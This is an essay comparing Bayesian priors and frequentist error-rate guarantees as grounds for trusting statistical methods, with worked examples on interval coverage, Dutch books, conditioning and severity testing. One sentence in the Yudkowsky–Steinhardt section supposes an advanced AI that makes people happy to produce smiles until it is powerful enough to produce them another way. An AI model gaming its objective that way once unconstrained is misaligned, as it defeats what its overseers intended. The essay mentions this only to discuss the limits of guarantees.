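# Good priors or guaranteed error rates: what justifies trusting a statistical method

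## What it means to trust a statistical method

Statistical inference means drawing conclusions about unknown quantities from data that vary by chance. Two patients on the same drug may fare differently, and a second poll of a thousand voters rarely matches the first exactly. A statistical method, or procedure, is a rule that turns any possible data set into a conclusion, such as an estimate, an interval, a test result or a decision. The unknown quantity, such as the drug's real effect or the real state of opinion, is called the parameter and is often written as θ (theta). To connect the data to the parameter, statisticians assume a model, or likelihood, which gives the probability of each possible data set for each value of the parameter.

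Bayesian methods also need a prior, a probability distribution over the parameter that the statistician chooses before using the data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior and the likelihood into a posterior, the distribution over the parameter after updating on the data. Estimates and intervals come straight from the posterior. Frequentist methods don't use a prior. Frequentists instead study the sampling distribution, which describes how a method's results would vary over repeated data sets with the parameter held fixed. They look for guarantees, statements about performance that hold for every parameter value, or every data sequence, that the assumptions allow. For example, a guarantee might state that at most 5% of tests on useless drugs will declare an effect. This limits the type I error rate, which is how often a test declares an effect when there is none.

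Everyone agrees that statistical methods should be reliable, but Martin (2023), in *Fisher's underworld and the behavioral–statistical reliability balance in scientific inference*, asks in what sense. A person can trust a method for the reasoning that leads from these data to this answer. She can also trust it for its error rate, as one trusts a thermometer that rarely misreads, without any special insight into today's reading. Helland, Hjort and Taraldsen (2026), in *Philosophical foundations of statistics*, similarly describe frequentist inference as the use of a measuring instrument together with a statement of its properties, and Bayesian inference as delivering a state of knowledge about the parameter itself.

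*The Right Call for Software Benchmarking* (2026), a paper on measuring software performance, treats the difference as one of timing. One can ask before the experiment how often the method will go wrong, or ask afterwards what follows from the data collected. The distinction is not strict, since a Bayesian can average over data not yet collected and a frequentist can condition on some features of the observed data. The paper favors the pre-experiment view, partly because developers run benchmarks repeatedly and partly because their computing environments are too complicated to model as a full Bayesian treatment would require.

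Neither kind of reason satisfies everyone. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) objects that a frequentist error rate is an average over all the data sets that might have occurred, and so tells the analyst little about the data at hand. Martin answers that the true value of a parameter is rarely known, so a critic can seldom check whether a particular conclusion was right and has to examine the reliability of the method instead. Most people who propose new methods seem to agree with him in practice. Of 45 published papers that Martin reviewed for *A possibility-theoretic solution to Basu's Bayesian–frequentist via media* (2023), 37 paid significant attention to the new method's frequentist performance.

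### Bayes, Laplace, Fisher, Neyman

The Bayesian approach is the older one. In notes that his friend Richard Price published in 1763, Thomas Bayes (1701–1761) considered the chance that an event's probability lies between two limits, given how many times the event has happened and failed to happen. He imagined throwing a ball onto a table, marking where it stopped, and then throwing a second ball n times, counting the throws that ended to the right of the mark. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, points out that the prior here comes from the apparatus rather than from anyone's opinion, and goes so far as to call Bayes the first non-Bayesian. The first ball is equally likely to hold any place in the left-to-right order of the n + 1 resting points, so every count from 0 to n has probability 1/(n + 1), which amounts to a uniform prior on the unknown probability.

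The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace developed the idea into a general method, mainly in his 1812 treatise. He believed in a deterministic universe, as the course text *Bayesian vs. frequentist probability* notes, so for him a probability could only describe what he did not know.

Ronald Fisher (1890–1962) wanted to avoid priors. He recommended maximum likelihood, which picks the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. *James–Stein Estimation and Ridge Regression*, a chapter of Bradley Efron and Trevor Hastie's textbook, calls maximum likelihood arguably the most influential piece of applied mathematics of the twentieth century. Jerzy Neyman (1894–1981), working with Egon Pearson, then introduced the theory of hypothesis tests and confidence intervals, which Kass's *Statistical Inference* (2011) counts as a permanent contribution. Textbooks tend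 to justify these tools by imagining one experiment repeated forever. According to Berger's *Four Types of Frequentism and Their Interplay with Bayesianism* (2023), Neyman's own motive was more practical. He wanted a procedure that people use many times on different real problems to be right as often as they report.

Fisher and Neyman disagreed with each other too, and *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026) describes present-day frequentist practice as a hybrid of their ideas and Pearson's. Helland and colleagues find the dispute between frequentists and Bayesians less severe than it was in papers from before about 2000, and note that the two schools often reach similar results.

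### Three disputes under one name

The quarrel lasted partly because people treated several questions as one. The mathematician Andrew Critch separates them in *Frequentist vs Bayesian breakdown*. One question, about belief, is whether a person's expectations should always take the form of probabilities and change as probabilities change. Another, about meaning, is whether a die's one-in-six chance of landing on three is a degree of confidence or a fact about dice, such as a long-run frequency. There is also the practical question of whether to use the method usually labeled "Bayesian" or the one usually labeled "frequentist" on a given project.

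Someone can give the Bayesian answer to one of these questions without giving it to all of them, though people tend to assume otherwise. Critch, for example, thinks beliefs should behave as probabilities, but he regards what the word "probability" refers to as a choice of vocabulary, and his choice of method depends on the project. If he is confident in the model but expects θ to differ from one situation to the next, he wants the estimate with the best success rate across all the data sets the model could produce, as frequentists usually do. If he doubts the model, or expects θ to stay put, he wants the estimate with the best expected success given the data he has. Conversely, an engineer who thinks all probabilities are frequencies can consistently apply Bayes' theorem when the prior is itself a frequency, as it was on Bayes's table.

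Whether to trust a method is a question for the practical dispute, but the other two disputes affect it in places. For instance, if rational beliefs must be probabilities, that is a reason to have a prior at all, and some of the theorems people cite to prove Bayesian methods optimal start from that premise. If probabilities can only be frequencies, a prior over a single constant of nature has no meaning.

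### One observation, worked through

A small example shows what each school measures. Suppose an instrument gives one reading X, which is normally distributed with mean θ and variance 1, and the prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and variance 1.

The posterior density is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, or exp(−θ²/2) · exp(−(X − θ)²/2). Completing the square shows that, as a function of θ, this is proportional to exp(−(θ − X/2)²), so the posterior is normal with mean X/2 and variance 1/2. The Bayes estimate is therefore X/2, half the reading. If X = 2, the Bayesian estimates 1, while somebody with no prior would estimate 2.

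We can compare the estimates X and X/2 by their risk, which is the average loss over the sampling distribution as a function of the parameter θ. Here the loss is the squared distance from the truth. The risk of X is its variance, 1, at every θ. Halving X cuts the variance to 1/4, but it also pulls the estimate toward zero by θ/2 on average, which adds θ²/4 to the risk. The risk of X/2 is therefore 1/4 + θ²/4, which is below 1 when θ is within about 1.73 of zero. The prior puts about 92% of its probability in that range.

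A Bayesian will look at a method's risk averaged over the prior. Under this prior θ² averages 1, so X/2 has average risk 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2, half that of X. A frequentist may care more about worst-case risk, the largest risk over all parameter values. The risk of X/2 is 25.25 at θ = 10 and grows without limit as θ moves farther from 0. The risk of X never exceeds 1, and no method has a smaller worst-case risk, which makes X minimax for this problem. Efron and Morris designed compromise rules to avoid the Bayes estimate's high risk far from the prior mean while still performing well when the prior holds.

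In *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, Vassend, Sober and Fitelson compare three ways to estimate a population's mean height from a sample: the sample mean, half the sample mean, and the sample median. A method is admissible when no other method does at least as well at every parameter value and better at some. The median is inadmissible because the sample mean has lower risk whatever the true mean height. The sample mean is admissible for a single normal population, but its risk curve crosses that of half the sample mean, as the curves for X and X/2 do. Since neither X nor X/2 is at least as good everywhere, the choice between them has to rest on something else.

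Whether the Bayes estimate X/2 is better than the raw reading depends on which values of θ turn up in use. If they centre on 0 with variance v, the average risk of X/2 is 1/4 + v/4, which is below the raw reading's risk of 1 as long as v is less than 3. (If they centre on some other number m, v + m² replaces v.) So the prior can understate the variance by a factor of three before the Bayes estimate becomes worse than the raw reading. That leaves a fair amount of room for error in the estimate, but the interval has less.

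A credible interval is one that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. Here the central 95% credible interval is X/2 ± 1.386. The frequentist alternative is X ± 1.96. Coverage is how often a method's intervals contain the true value, and a 95% confidence interval comes from a method with coverage of at least 95% at every parameter value. X ± 1.96 qualifies, with exactly 95% everywhere. The credible interval is about 30% shorter, and its coverage depends heavily on θ:

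| True θ | Risk of X | Risk of X/2 | Coverage of X ± 1.96 | Coverage of X/2 ± 1.386 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 95% | 96% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 95% | 78% |
| 3 | 1 | 2.50 | 95% | 41% |
| Average over the prior | 1 | 0.50 | 95% | 95% |

The bottom right figure is exact because each posterior puts 95% of its probability inside the interval. If θ really comes from the prior, 95% of all such intervals therefore contain it. Andrew Gelman's *Bayesian inferences and frequentist evaluations* (2026) describes this as an automatic property of Bayesian inference. A Bayesian who says "95%" and a frequentist who says "41% when θ is 3" are both right about the same interval. They disagree about how much θ = 3 should count. Under the prior, a value that far from zero comes up about once in 370 cases, but the frequentist will ask what justifies such confidence in the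 prior.

Tests built on the two intervals differ in the same way. Each test rejects θ = 0 when zero lies outside its interval. The type I error rate is 5% with X ± 1.96 and under 1% with the credible interval. But if θ is 2, the first test detects the effect 52% of the time and the second only 22%. The tests disagree at X = 2, where the confidence interval, from 0.04 to 3.96, just excludes zero and the credible interval, from −0.39 to 2.39, includes it.

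Both parties can accept calibration as a standard, meaning that stated probabilities should match observed frequencies. In the example given by *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026), an analyst who repeatedly assigns probability 0.80 to comparable claims should find that roughly 80% of them are true. Berger thinks even a Bayesian should reject a computer program that reports 90% confidence on average over many uses if only 70% of its intervals contain the truth. By this standard, the interval X/2 ± 1.386 starts to fail well before the estimate X/2 becomes less accurate than X. At v = 3, where X/2 and X have the same mean squared error, the nominal 95% interval contains θ only 83% of the time.

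X ± 1.96 also has a weakness, because its coverage is guaranteed for every θ only within the model. If the instrument's errors in fact have variance 4, coverage drops to about 67% whatever θ is. A model is misspecified when, as here, no parameter value describes how the data really arise. The Bayesian interval rests on the same model, so it is vulnerable too. Kass remarks that people can test such assumptions only crudely and can almost never verify them.

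### What a good prior is close to

So far v has stood for the distribution of the θ values that occur where people use the method, and a good prior has meant one close to that distribution. Many Bayesians instead call a prior good if it is close to well-informed belief about the parameter, whether or not any population of parameters exists. The right meaning is disputed. Ritov uses the name "subjective Bayesian" only for people whose priors report their beliefs, and doubts that people whose priors have a frequency meaning are really Bayesians, since every frequentist would accept such a prior.

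A prior can match someone's beliefs but not the observed frequencies. Suppose a factory's records on thousands of parts show that θ varies with variance 4, but an engineer sincerely believes the variance is 1. If she uses that belief as her prior, her estimates have an average risk of 1.25, worse than the raw measurements, and her 95% intervals contain the true value 78% of the time. A physicist measuring a single constant of nature has no such records and may have only belief to go on. In the 2025 *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis*, Norman Matloff accepted that everyone acts on priors in daily life, but wanted them kept out of scientific research because they are subjective.

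Frequentists cannot entirely avoid talking about populations. *Bayesian versus Frequentist* quotes the statistician Donald Rubin, who describes frequentists as choosing procedures that work well across a population of situations and then treating the one real situation as a random draw from it. Somebody has to decide which situations belong in that population. The choice doesn't affect the coverage of X ± 1.96, which is the same at every θ, but it can change the coverage of X/2 ± 1.386 from 99% to 41% or lower.

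## The case for reasoning from a prior

Bayesians give two main reasons for starting from a prior even when nobody has records of how the parameter varies. The first is that anyone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will contradict herself. The second is that a posterior, unlike an error rate, is conditional on the data actually collected.

### Bets that lose for certain

Suppose someone is 51% confident that it will rain tomorrow and 51% confident that it won't. If she treats her confidence as a fair price, she will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She will then have spent $1.02 and will collect $1 whether or not it rains. A set of bets like this, which loses money however things turn out, is called a Dutch book. The numbers come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. If her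 two prices had added up to 98 cents, a bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her, and she would still have lost 2 cents.

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the general result in the 1920s and 1930s. If a person's prices break any rule of probability, a bookmaker can put together a set of bets that she considers individually fair but that is certain to lose her money overall. If her prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets can do this. So someone who is willing to quote a bookmaker odds on any claim about θ before seeing the data needs a prior.

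A similar argument supports using Bayes' theorem to update beliefs. Suppose someone gives an event E probability 0.5 and thinks a hypothesis H would have probability 0.6 if E happened, but always lowers that to 0.5 when E happens. A bookmaker who knows this habit sells her two tickets. The first costs 60 cents, pays $1 if H is true, and is refundable if E doesn't happen. The second costs 5 cents and pays 10 cents if E happens. If E doesn't happen, he refunds the 60 cents and keeps the 5. If E happens, he pays her 10 cents and buys back the ticket on H at her new price of 50 cents. Either way, she loses 5 cents. J. Dmitri Gallow cautions in a 2019 paper (abstract on PhilArchive) that theorems of this kind need substantial assumptions about which evidence the person might receive.

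The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that all these arguments also assume a link between belief and betting. A frequentist who declines to bet on θ loses nothing.

### What Cox and Savage assume

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox derived the rules of probability without appealing to betting, by asking what rules a numerical measure of plausibility should follow. He assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B once A is known. "A and B and C" can be built by joining C to "A and B" or by joining "B and C" to A, and both must give the same answer. If the combining rule is smooth enough, it follows that plausibilities can be rescaled so that the rule is multiplication and the plausibility of "not A" is one minus that of A. Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, in *What Keeps a Bayesian Awake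 At Night?*, illustrate the consistency requirement with updating, where a person should end up with the same beliefs whether she takes in the data all at once or one point at a time.

The gap in Cox's theorem is its requirement that the combining rule be "smooth enough". Joseph Halpern showed in *A Counter Example to Theorems of Cox and Fine* (2011) that the theorem fails when there are only finitely many propositions. The consistency requirement then constrains the combining rule at only finitely many values, which leaves room for systems that aren't probability under any relabeling. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian*, an essay against treating Bayes as the universal ideal, notes that the original theorem doesn't cover the roll of a die. Mathematicians have since proved repaired versions, and *From Propositional Logic to Plausible Reasoning* (2017) offers one that yields rational-valued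 probabilities from a different set of requirements. But Halpern collected several sets of sufficient assumptions in *Cox's Theorem Revisited* and judged all of them rather strong and arguably not natural.

In 1954, Leonard Savage derived a person's prior from her preferences among actions. He assumed that she can rank all the actions open to her, that the ranking is consistent, and that her ranking of two actions doesn't depend on circumstances in which they lead to the same result. From these and some more technical axioms, he showed that she acts as if she had one prior probability distribution over the possible states of the world and one scale of how good each outcome is, and always chose the action with the best expected outcome.

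The requirement to ignore results that two plans share rules out choosing by worst case, as minimax methods do. Suppose plan A costs 1 and plan B costs 5 if the day stays dry, and both cost 10 if it rains. Someone who looks only at the largest possible cost is indifferent between them, but she would prefer A if both plans were free in the rain. Her preference therefore depends on the cost in the rain, even though that cost is the same for both plans. A Bayesian will take this as a reason to doubt minimax, though a frequentist who likes minimax methods can doubt the requirement instead.

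De Finetti also had an argument for people who accept probabilities for data but not for parameters. If the order of observations doesn't affect the probability someone assigns to a sequence, however long the sequence gets, then her probabilities are exactly those she would get by putting a prior on an unknown parameter, so she has a prior even if she never wrote one down.

### Consistent but wrong

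The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, would rather spend his effort on matching reality than on being internally consistent. He imagines a trader about to run a program that will earn thousands of dollars. A colleague insists that she first add checks to make sure no subset of her trades loses money. The checks would slow the program down, and she would do better to write the next profitable one.

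A bettor can be coherent and still lose money on average. If a winning ticket on a fair coin pays $1, someone who buys both heads and tails at 51 cents each is certain to lose 2 cents on every pair. Someone who prices heads at 90 cents and tails at 10 is coherent, and no bookmaker can be sure of beating her on a given toss, but she loses 40 cents on average each time she buys a ticket on heads. The engineer who sincerely underestimated how much her factory's parts varied was coherent in the same way.

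Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, replied to Steinhardt in the comments below the essay. He argued that if a set of rules inherently produces Dutch books, some of its answers must be wrong, and would stay wrong even with well-calibrated prior knowledge and unlimited computing power. The rules therefore can't be the correct account of reasoning, however useful they are. This seems right, since incoherent prices can't all be correct. But removing the incoherence doesn't necessarily bring anyone closer to the truth, because countless sets of beliefs are coherent and the theorems give no way to choose among them. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* adds that coherence is brittle, because all real reasoners must approximate Bayes, and doing so already breaks the conditions of the theorems.

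### Two observations and an interval

A separate Bayesian argument starts from the data in hand. Jaynes (1990), in *Probability Theory as Logic*, held that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases. The standard example for that view goes back to a 1939 paper by B. L. Welch. Two observations come independently from a uniform distribution on [θ − ½, θ + ½], and the analyst reports the interval from the smaller to the larger. Each observation is equally likely to fall above or below θ, and the interval misses θ only when both fall on the same side. That has probability ¼ + ¼, so the interval's coverage is exactly 50% whatever θ is.

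Once the analyst sees the data, 50% is rarely sensible to report. Let r be the gap between the two observations. If r is more than ½, they must lie on opposite sides of θ, because no observation is more than ½ from θ, so the interval between them certainly contains θ. If r is 0.01, the analyst has learned little more than that θ is within about ½ of both points, and an interval of width 0.01 is very unlikely to contain it.

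We can calculate how unlikely this is by starting with a flat prior, which treats all values of θ alike. The likelihood is the same for every θ within ½ of both observations and zero for every other θ. The posterior is therefore uniform from the larger observation minus ½ to the smaller plus ½, a stretch of length 1 − r. The reported interval has length r and the same midpoint, so when r is at most ½, it fits inside this stretch and has posterior probability r/(1 − r).

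| Gap r, which is also the width of the interval | Length of the range of possible θ | Probability that the interval contains θ | Width of the central 50% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% | 0.495 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 11% | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 33% | 0.375 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 67% | 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.05 |

The reported interval is narrowest when the data are least informative, which is the reverse of what a reader would expect.

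Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, describe the rescue of a ten-meter submarine. Its hatch is at its midpoint, and it releases two bubbles from random points along its length. The interval between the bubbles is a valid 50% confidence interval for the hatch's position, but when they surface half a meter apart, it contains the hatch only about 5% of the time. Neyman's criterion favors methods that exclude false values more often. The best method by that criterion uses the same interval whenever the bubbles are less than five meters apart and otherwise trims it to the possible locations. It does better on that criterion than the flat-prior Bayesian interval. For bubbles at 1 and 1.5 meters, it gives the interval from 1 to 1.5, though the hatch could be anywhere from −3.5 to 6. It gives the same interval for bubbles at −3.5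 and 6, when the hatch must be between 1 and 1.5.

Morey and colleagues conclude that a confidence level describes a procedure, and that it is a fallacy to read it as the probability that a particular observed interval contains the true value. They want researchers to report credible intervals, together with the prior. Neyman would have agreed about the fallacy. He thought the reasoning ended once the procedure was derived, and that the user then simply decides to act as if the interval were right. But few users think of intervals this way. According to the systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, people at every level of training, including those with long experience, treat the confidence level as the probability that their particular interval contains the true value.

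In a 1976 paper, Jaynes compared Bayesian and orthodox solutions to six common statistical problems and found the orthodox answers satisfactory only where they agreed closely with the Bayesian ones. The best known of the six, reprinted in his wording in *How long will my machine last?* (2023), concerns a device that cannot fail until a protective chemical runs out at time θ and fails at random after that. Suppose the average wait after θ is one hour, and three devices fail at 12, 14 and 16 hours, so θ can't be later than 12. The shortest 90% confidence interval built from the average failure time runs from about 12.2 to 13.9 hours, so every value in it is impossible. With a flat prior, the shortest 90% credible interval is 11.2 to 12.0.

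Frequentists can fairly answer that nobody should have used the average here. The earliest failure contains all the information about θ, and a 90% confidence interval built from it is also 11.2 to 12.0. Jaynes's example shows that coverage alone isn't enough to pick out a sensible method, but it doesn't show that frequentists can't find one.

### Error rates among similar data sets

Some frequentists reject the examples outright. Spanos (2012), in *Revisiting the Berger location model*, calls one of them rigged. Berger and Robert Wolpert imagined two observations, each equally likely to be θ − 1 or θ + 1. If the observations differ, their midpoint must be θ. If they agree, the analyst guesses that θ is one below them and is right half the time. The rule has 75% coverage, but anyone who looks at the data knows whether the figure should be 100% or 50%. Spanos objects that the set of possible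 observations itself depends on θ, that no optimality criterion justifies the rule, and that the calculation implicitly assigns probabilities to θ, which frequentist theory doesn't allow.

That last charge is mistaken. With θ fixed, the rule is right when the observations differ, which happens half the time, and when both equal θ + 1, which happens a quarter of the time, so the 75% needs no probability for θ. Spanos's objection that these models are peculiar is stronger. *On some counter-counter-examples about classical inference* likewise criticizes the examples instead of changing frequentist methods to handle them. But the same problem appears in ordinary statistics. Morey and colleagues note that among Student's t intervals, probably the most familiar in science, the wider ones contain the true value more often than the narrower ones. They also examine a published method for calculating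 an interval for the share of variation explained by differences between groups. In an experiment with three groups of ten people and a very small test statistic, it gives a 68% interval from 0 to 0.01, far narrower than the data warrant. With a slightly smaller statistic, the interval is empty.

A frequentist has a better reply, which is to accept the examples and measure how often the interval contains θ among data sets with the same gap r as the one observed. *Ancillaries and Conditional Inference* (Fraser, 2004) shows that, given r, the midpoint of the two observations is uniform on θ ± (1 − r)/2. The interval contains θ when the midpoint is within r/2 of it, which happens a fraction r/(1 − r) of the time, or always if r is at least 1/2. This matches the Bayesian's probability but requires no prior, and it holds for every θ. Averaging it over all possible gaps gives back the original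 50%. The frequentist can also build an interval with 50% coverage at every gap, and it is the same as the 50% credible interval from a flat prior.

Fraser's other example, adapted from the statistician David Cox, shows what goes wrong when analysts ignore this. A coin toss decides whether a laboratory uses a precise instrument with standard error 1 or a crude one with standard error 100. The usual 95% interval is the reading ± 1.96 for the precise instrument and ± 196 for the crude one. An analyst who wants only 95% coverage averaged over both instruments, and the shortest intervals on average, will prefer ± 5 and ± 164. Coverage is then nearly 100% with the precise instrument and 90% with the crude one, and the average width falls from 198 to 169. A consultant could advertise these shorter intervals, but clients with crude instruments would get less than 95% coverage. Fraser thinks the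 example counts against overall optimality as a goal, while Welch used a similar case to argue against conditioning.

One difficulty with conditioning is that the analyst must decide which data sets count as alike. Conditioning on the gap works well because its distribution is the same for every θ, so it shows how informative the data are but not where θ lies. Statisticians call such a quantity ancillary. Some models have no useful ancillary quantity, and others have several that lead to different answers. If only data sets identical to the observed one count as alike, the interval contains θ in all of them or in none, and the error rate is useless. Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem, and Morey and colleagues raise it against their critics in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* (2015). The Bayesian avoids it by conditioning on all the data but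 must supply a prior, which can change the answer. With two observations 0.01 apart, a rescuer who already had a good idea where the submarine was might give the interval a probability far above or below 1%.

Sewell (2024), in *Hypothesis testing and confidence sets*, argues for Bayesian methods more strongly than most and wants schools and universities to teach frequentist tests and intervals mainly as history. In one of his constructed problems, no fixed frequentist test gives any information about which of two values is true, while the posterior may show which one is. Such cases count against using an unconditional error rate to report on one data set, but not against using it to choose a procedure before any data arrive.

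### Bayes as a background standard

In his exchange with Steinhardt, Yudkowsky described Bayesianism as a background account of reasoning that underlies everything else, so that when a frequentist algorithm works, there should be a Bayesian explanation of why. He is happy to run the algorithm and doesn't require anyone to use Bayesian methods. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* reports that his favorite comparison for Bayesianism is the Carnot engine, the ideal that limits the efficiency of any real engine.

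Stephens (2023), in *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers*, shows how useful it can be to explain standard methods in terms of priors. X ± 1.96 is a 95% credible interval if the prior is nearly flat around X, so people who misread a confidence interval as having a 95% chance of containing θ are in effect assuming such a prior. That is a poor assumption when θ is likely to be near zero. Ridge regression, which shrinks estimated coefficients toward zero, gives the best estimates on average if the true coefficients come from a normal distribution centered at zero. Geneticists often rank thousands of possible effects by p-value, which makes sense from a Bayesian viewpoint if effects tend to be larger where the measurements are noisier. That is plausible when the noise comes from a gene variant being rare, but unlikely when the variant is hard to reconstruct from incomplete data. Someone who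 knew only the error rates might not have noticed that the ranking will mislead in the second case.

Yudkowsky said that to be persuaded his claim was wrong, he would need to see refutations of the Dutch book argument, Cox's theorem and two related results, along with a rival theory that survived the same scrutiny. Short of that, he wanted a case where the Bayesian rules give the wrong answer even with well-calibrated prior knowledge and unlimited computing power. Critics point to methods that work but have no natural Bayesian explanation. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, is unbiased and so can't be the Bayes estimate under any genuine prior, although very wide priors come close. Stephens believes that no prior makes the lasso, a popular method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, a posterior mean. A commenter on Steinhardt's essay cited an algorithm for discovering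 causal structure for which nobody knew how to write down a likelihood.

These examples don't meet Yudkowsky's test, since in each a Bayesian with unlimited computing power might still do better. But the test is hard to meet, because it assumes the Bayesian has a good prior. *Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* also argues that people usually find a Bayesian explanation for a method after it has been shown to work, and that they could find one for almost any algorithm, however bad. If so, having a Bayesian explanation is weak evidence that a method is good.

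Steinhardt replied that the standard doesn't determine which method to use. Wald proved, roughly, that for any method some Bayesian method does at least as well, but his theorem doesn't identify the prior to use, and many Bayesian methods are terrible. Steinhardt would choose a method that is close to the best over one that performs badly but that no other method dominates. Yudkowsky was thinking partly of advanced AI, and he doubted that guarantees based on past behavior would hold when circumstances changed. For example, an AI might produce smiles by making people happy until it is powerful enough to produce them some other way. Steinhardt answered that Bayesians have the same problem, because they still have to justify giving the dangerous possibility a low prior probability.

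Stephens's own work shows that the Bayesian standard may give little help in choosing a method in practice. Geneticists often have to fill in missing genotypes before looking for links to a trait. The Bayesian recipe is to draw many plausible versions of the missing data, analyze each and average the results. Most analysts instead fill in one best guess and treat it as observed, which ignores the uncertainty. Stephens and a colleague found that the single guess could be more reliable than an average over even quite a large number of draws, because the average was so noisy. Yudkowsky could call both methods approximations to the same posterior, but choosing between them took a comparison on data.

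## The case for guarantees that hold whatever the truth

A frequentist can agree that a good prior is worth having and still doubt that scientists often have one. In *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation* (1937), Neyman called Bayes' theorem a "theoretically perfect solution" when the prior is known, but he thought it rarely is. The parameter is usually a constant, such as the average income of Londoners in 1935, so it has no frequency distribution. Even when it varies, people seldom know how.

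### Right 95% of the time, whatever θ is

Neyman therefore looked for rules that have the same coverage at every value of θ. If that coverage is 95%, about 95% of the intervals will contain the true value in the long run, whatever the values of θ are.

He compared the designer of such a rule to the organizer of a game of chance in which every available bet has the same probability of winning. The bank can work out how often it will win without knowing how the gamblers will bet. In the same way, the statistician can work out how often the rule will be right without knowing which values of θ are common.

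The problems don't have to resemble each other for the error rate to hold. If a statistician computes 1,000 intervals at the 95% level on unrelated questions, with the right model each time, she should expect 50 misses. If the problems are independent, the count will usually fall between about 36 and 64. Similarly, if she always tests at the 5% level, she will reject about 5% of the true hypotheses she tests, or fewer. Neyman (1977), in *Frequentist Probability and Frequentist Statistics*, complained that scientists kept telling him error rates made sense only for someone who tests the same hypothesis again and again. He meant them to apply to a mixed sequence of problems from astronomy, highway traffic, radiation biology and weather modification. He invited doubters to make up a few hundred unrelated problems and check the error rate on a computer.

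These guarantees require a correct model, as Neyman noted in a 1937 footnote. Forty years later he had an example of what can go wrong. Whitetop was a five-year American experiment on whether seeding clouds from aircraft increases rainfall, and a random draw was supposed to decide which days to seed. Rainfall on seeded days turned out to be about 20% lower, over an area larger than the United Kingdom. But Neyman and his colleagues found that less rain had also fallen on those days in the hours before seeding began, in places 90 to 180 miles away. He suspected that crews had sometimes ignored the draw and stayed on the ground in stormy weather. If so, the error rates had been calculated for a random draw that the crews didn't always follow. Neyman concluded that the data were not reliable evidence about seeding.

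A statistician also needs a criterion besides coverage to choose among valid rules. Suppose ten observations come from a uniform distribution between 0 and θ. One 90% confidence interval runs from 1.54 to 2.86 times their average. Another runs from the largest observation to 1.26 times that value. Neyman simulated 100 data sets and found that each interval contained θ about 90% of the time, but the second was much more precise. If θ is 100, the average widths are about 66 and 24. For the same reason, he and Pearson also wanted tests to have high power, meaning a high chance of detecting an effect that exists. Neyman thought an experiment with a 1% type I error rate and a 2% chance of detecting a large effect wasn't worth performing.

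Somebody also has to decide which error to limit. When scientists test whether a food additive causes cancer, its manufacturer will most want to avoid condemning a harmless product, and consumers to avoid approving a dangerous one. The two groups would therefore apply the 5% limit to opposite errors. Neyman accepted that this choice is subjective.

### Tests that would have exposed the error

Knowing that a rule is right 95% of the time may not seem like much of a reason to believe its result in a particular case. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) treats good long-run performance as necessary but not sufficient, and asks how well the test could have exposed an error in the claim at issue. On her account, data are evidence for a claim only if they agree with it and would very probably have agreed with it less well if it were false. She calls that probability the severity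 with which the claim has passed the test. The idea develops Karl Popper's view that scientists learn by trying to refute their hypotheses.

In *First Look at N-P Methods as Severe Tests* (2025), Mayo imagines a water plant that should not discharge water with a mean temperature much above 150 degrees Fahrenheit. After an accident, inspectors take 100 measurements at random times and get an average of 152 degrees. Each measurement has a standard deviation of 10 degrees, so the standard error of the average is 10/√100 = 1 degree. A test that rejects the hypothesis that the true mean is at most 150 whenever the average reaches 152 has a type I error rate of about 2%.

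The inspectors could justify acting on this result by saying that such rules seldom lead to false alarms. Mayo agrees that false alarms are rare, but gives a different reason for believing that this plant is too hot now. If μ were 150 or lower, the average would have been below 152 about 98% of the time.

We can do the same calculation for the stronger claim that μ is above 151. If that claim is false, the error is hardest to detect when μ is exactly 151. The average would then be at most 152 with probability 0.84, which is the claim's severity. In general, the severity of "μ is above m" is the probability that a standard normal variable is below 152 − m. If the average had been 151, the test wouldn't have rejected, and the inspectors would want to know which upper limits on μ they could claim. The severity of "μ is at most m" would then be the probability of an average above 151 if μ were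 m.

| m, in degrees | Severity of "μ is above m" after an average of 152 | Severity of "μ is at most m" after an average of 151 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 151 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 152 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 153 | 0.16 | 0.98 |

So an average of 152 is good evidence that the water is hotter than 150 degrees, but poor evidence that it is hotter than 153, the temperature that would be an emergency in Mayo's example. An average of 151 is fairly good evidence that μ is no higher than 152, but it doesn't show that the plant complies with the limit, even though the test doesn't reject compliance.

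Mayo's severities in the table equal the posterior probabilities that a flat prior would give, but the two differ when researchers search for a result. Suppose a researcher compares two groups on 20 independent outcomes, none of which really differs, and reports only the most striking difference. The chance that at least one test at the 5% level will reject is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A difference that only just reaches that level therefore has a severity of 0.36, instead of the 0.95 it would have had if the researcher had chosen that outcome in advance.

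Many Bayesians measure evidence by the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. It is the same whether the researcher chose the outcome before or after looking at the data, which Mayo thinks makes strong evidence too easy to find. There is a similar dispute about whether it matters when data collection stopped. Mayo also objects that the two hypotheses needn't cover all the possibilities. One white swan gives an infinite Bayes factor for "90% of swans are white" over "all swans are black", but it hardly tests the 90% figure.

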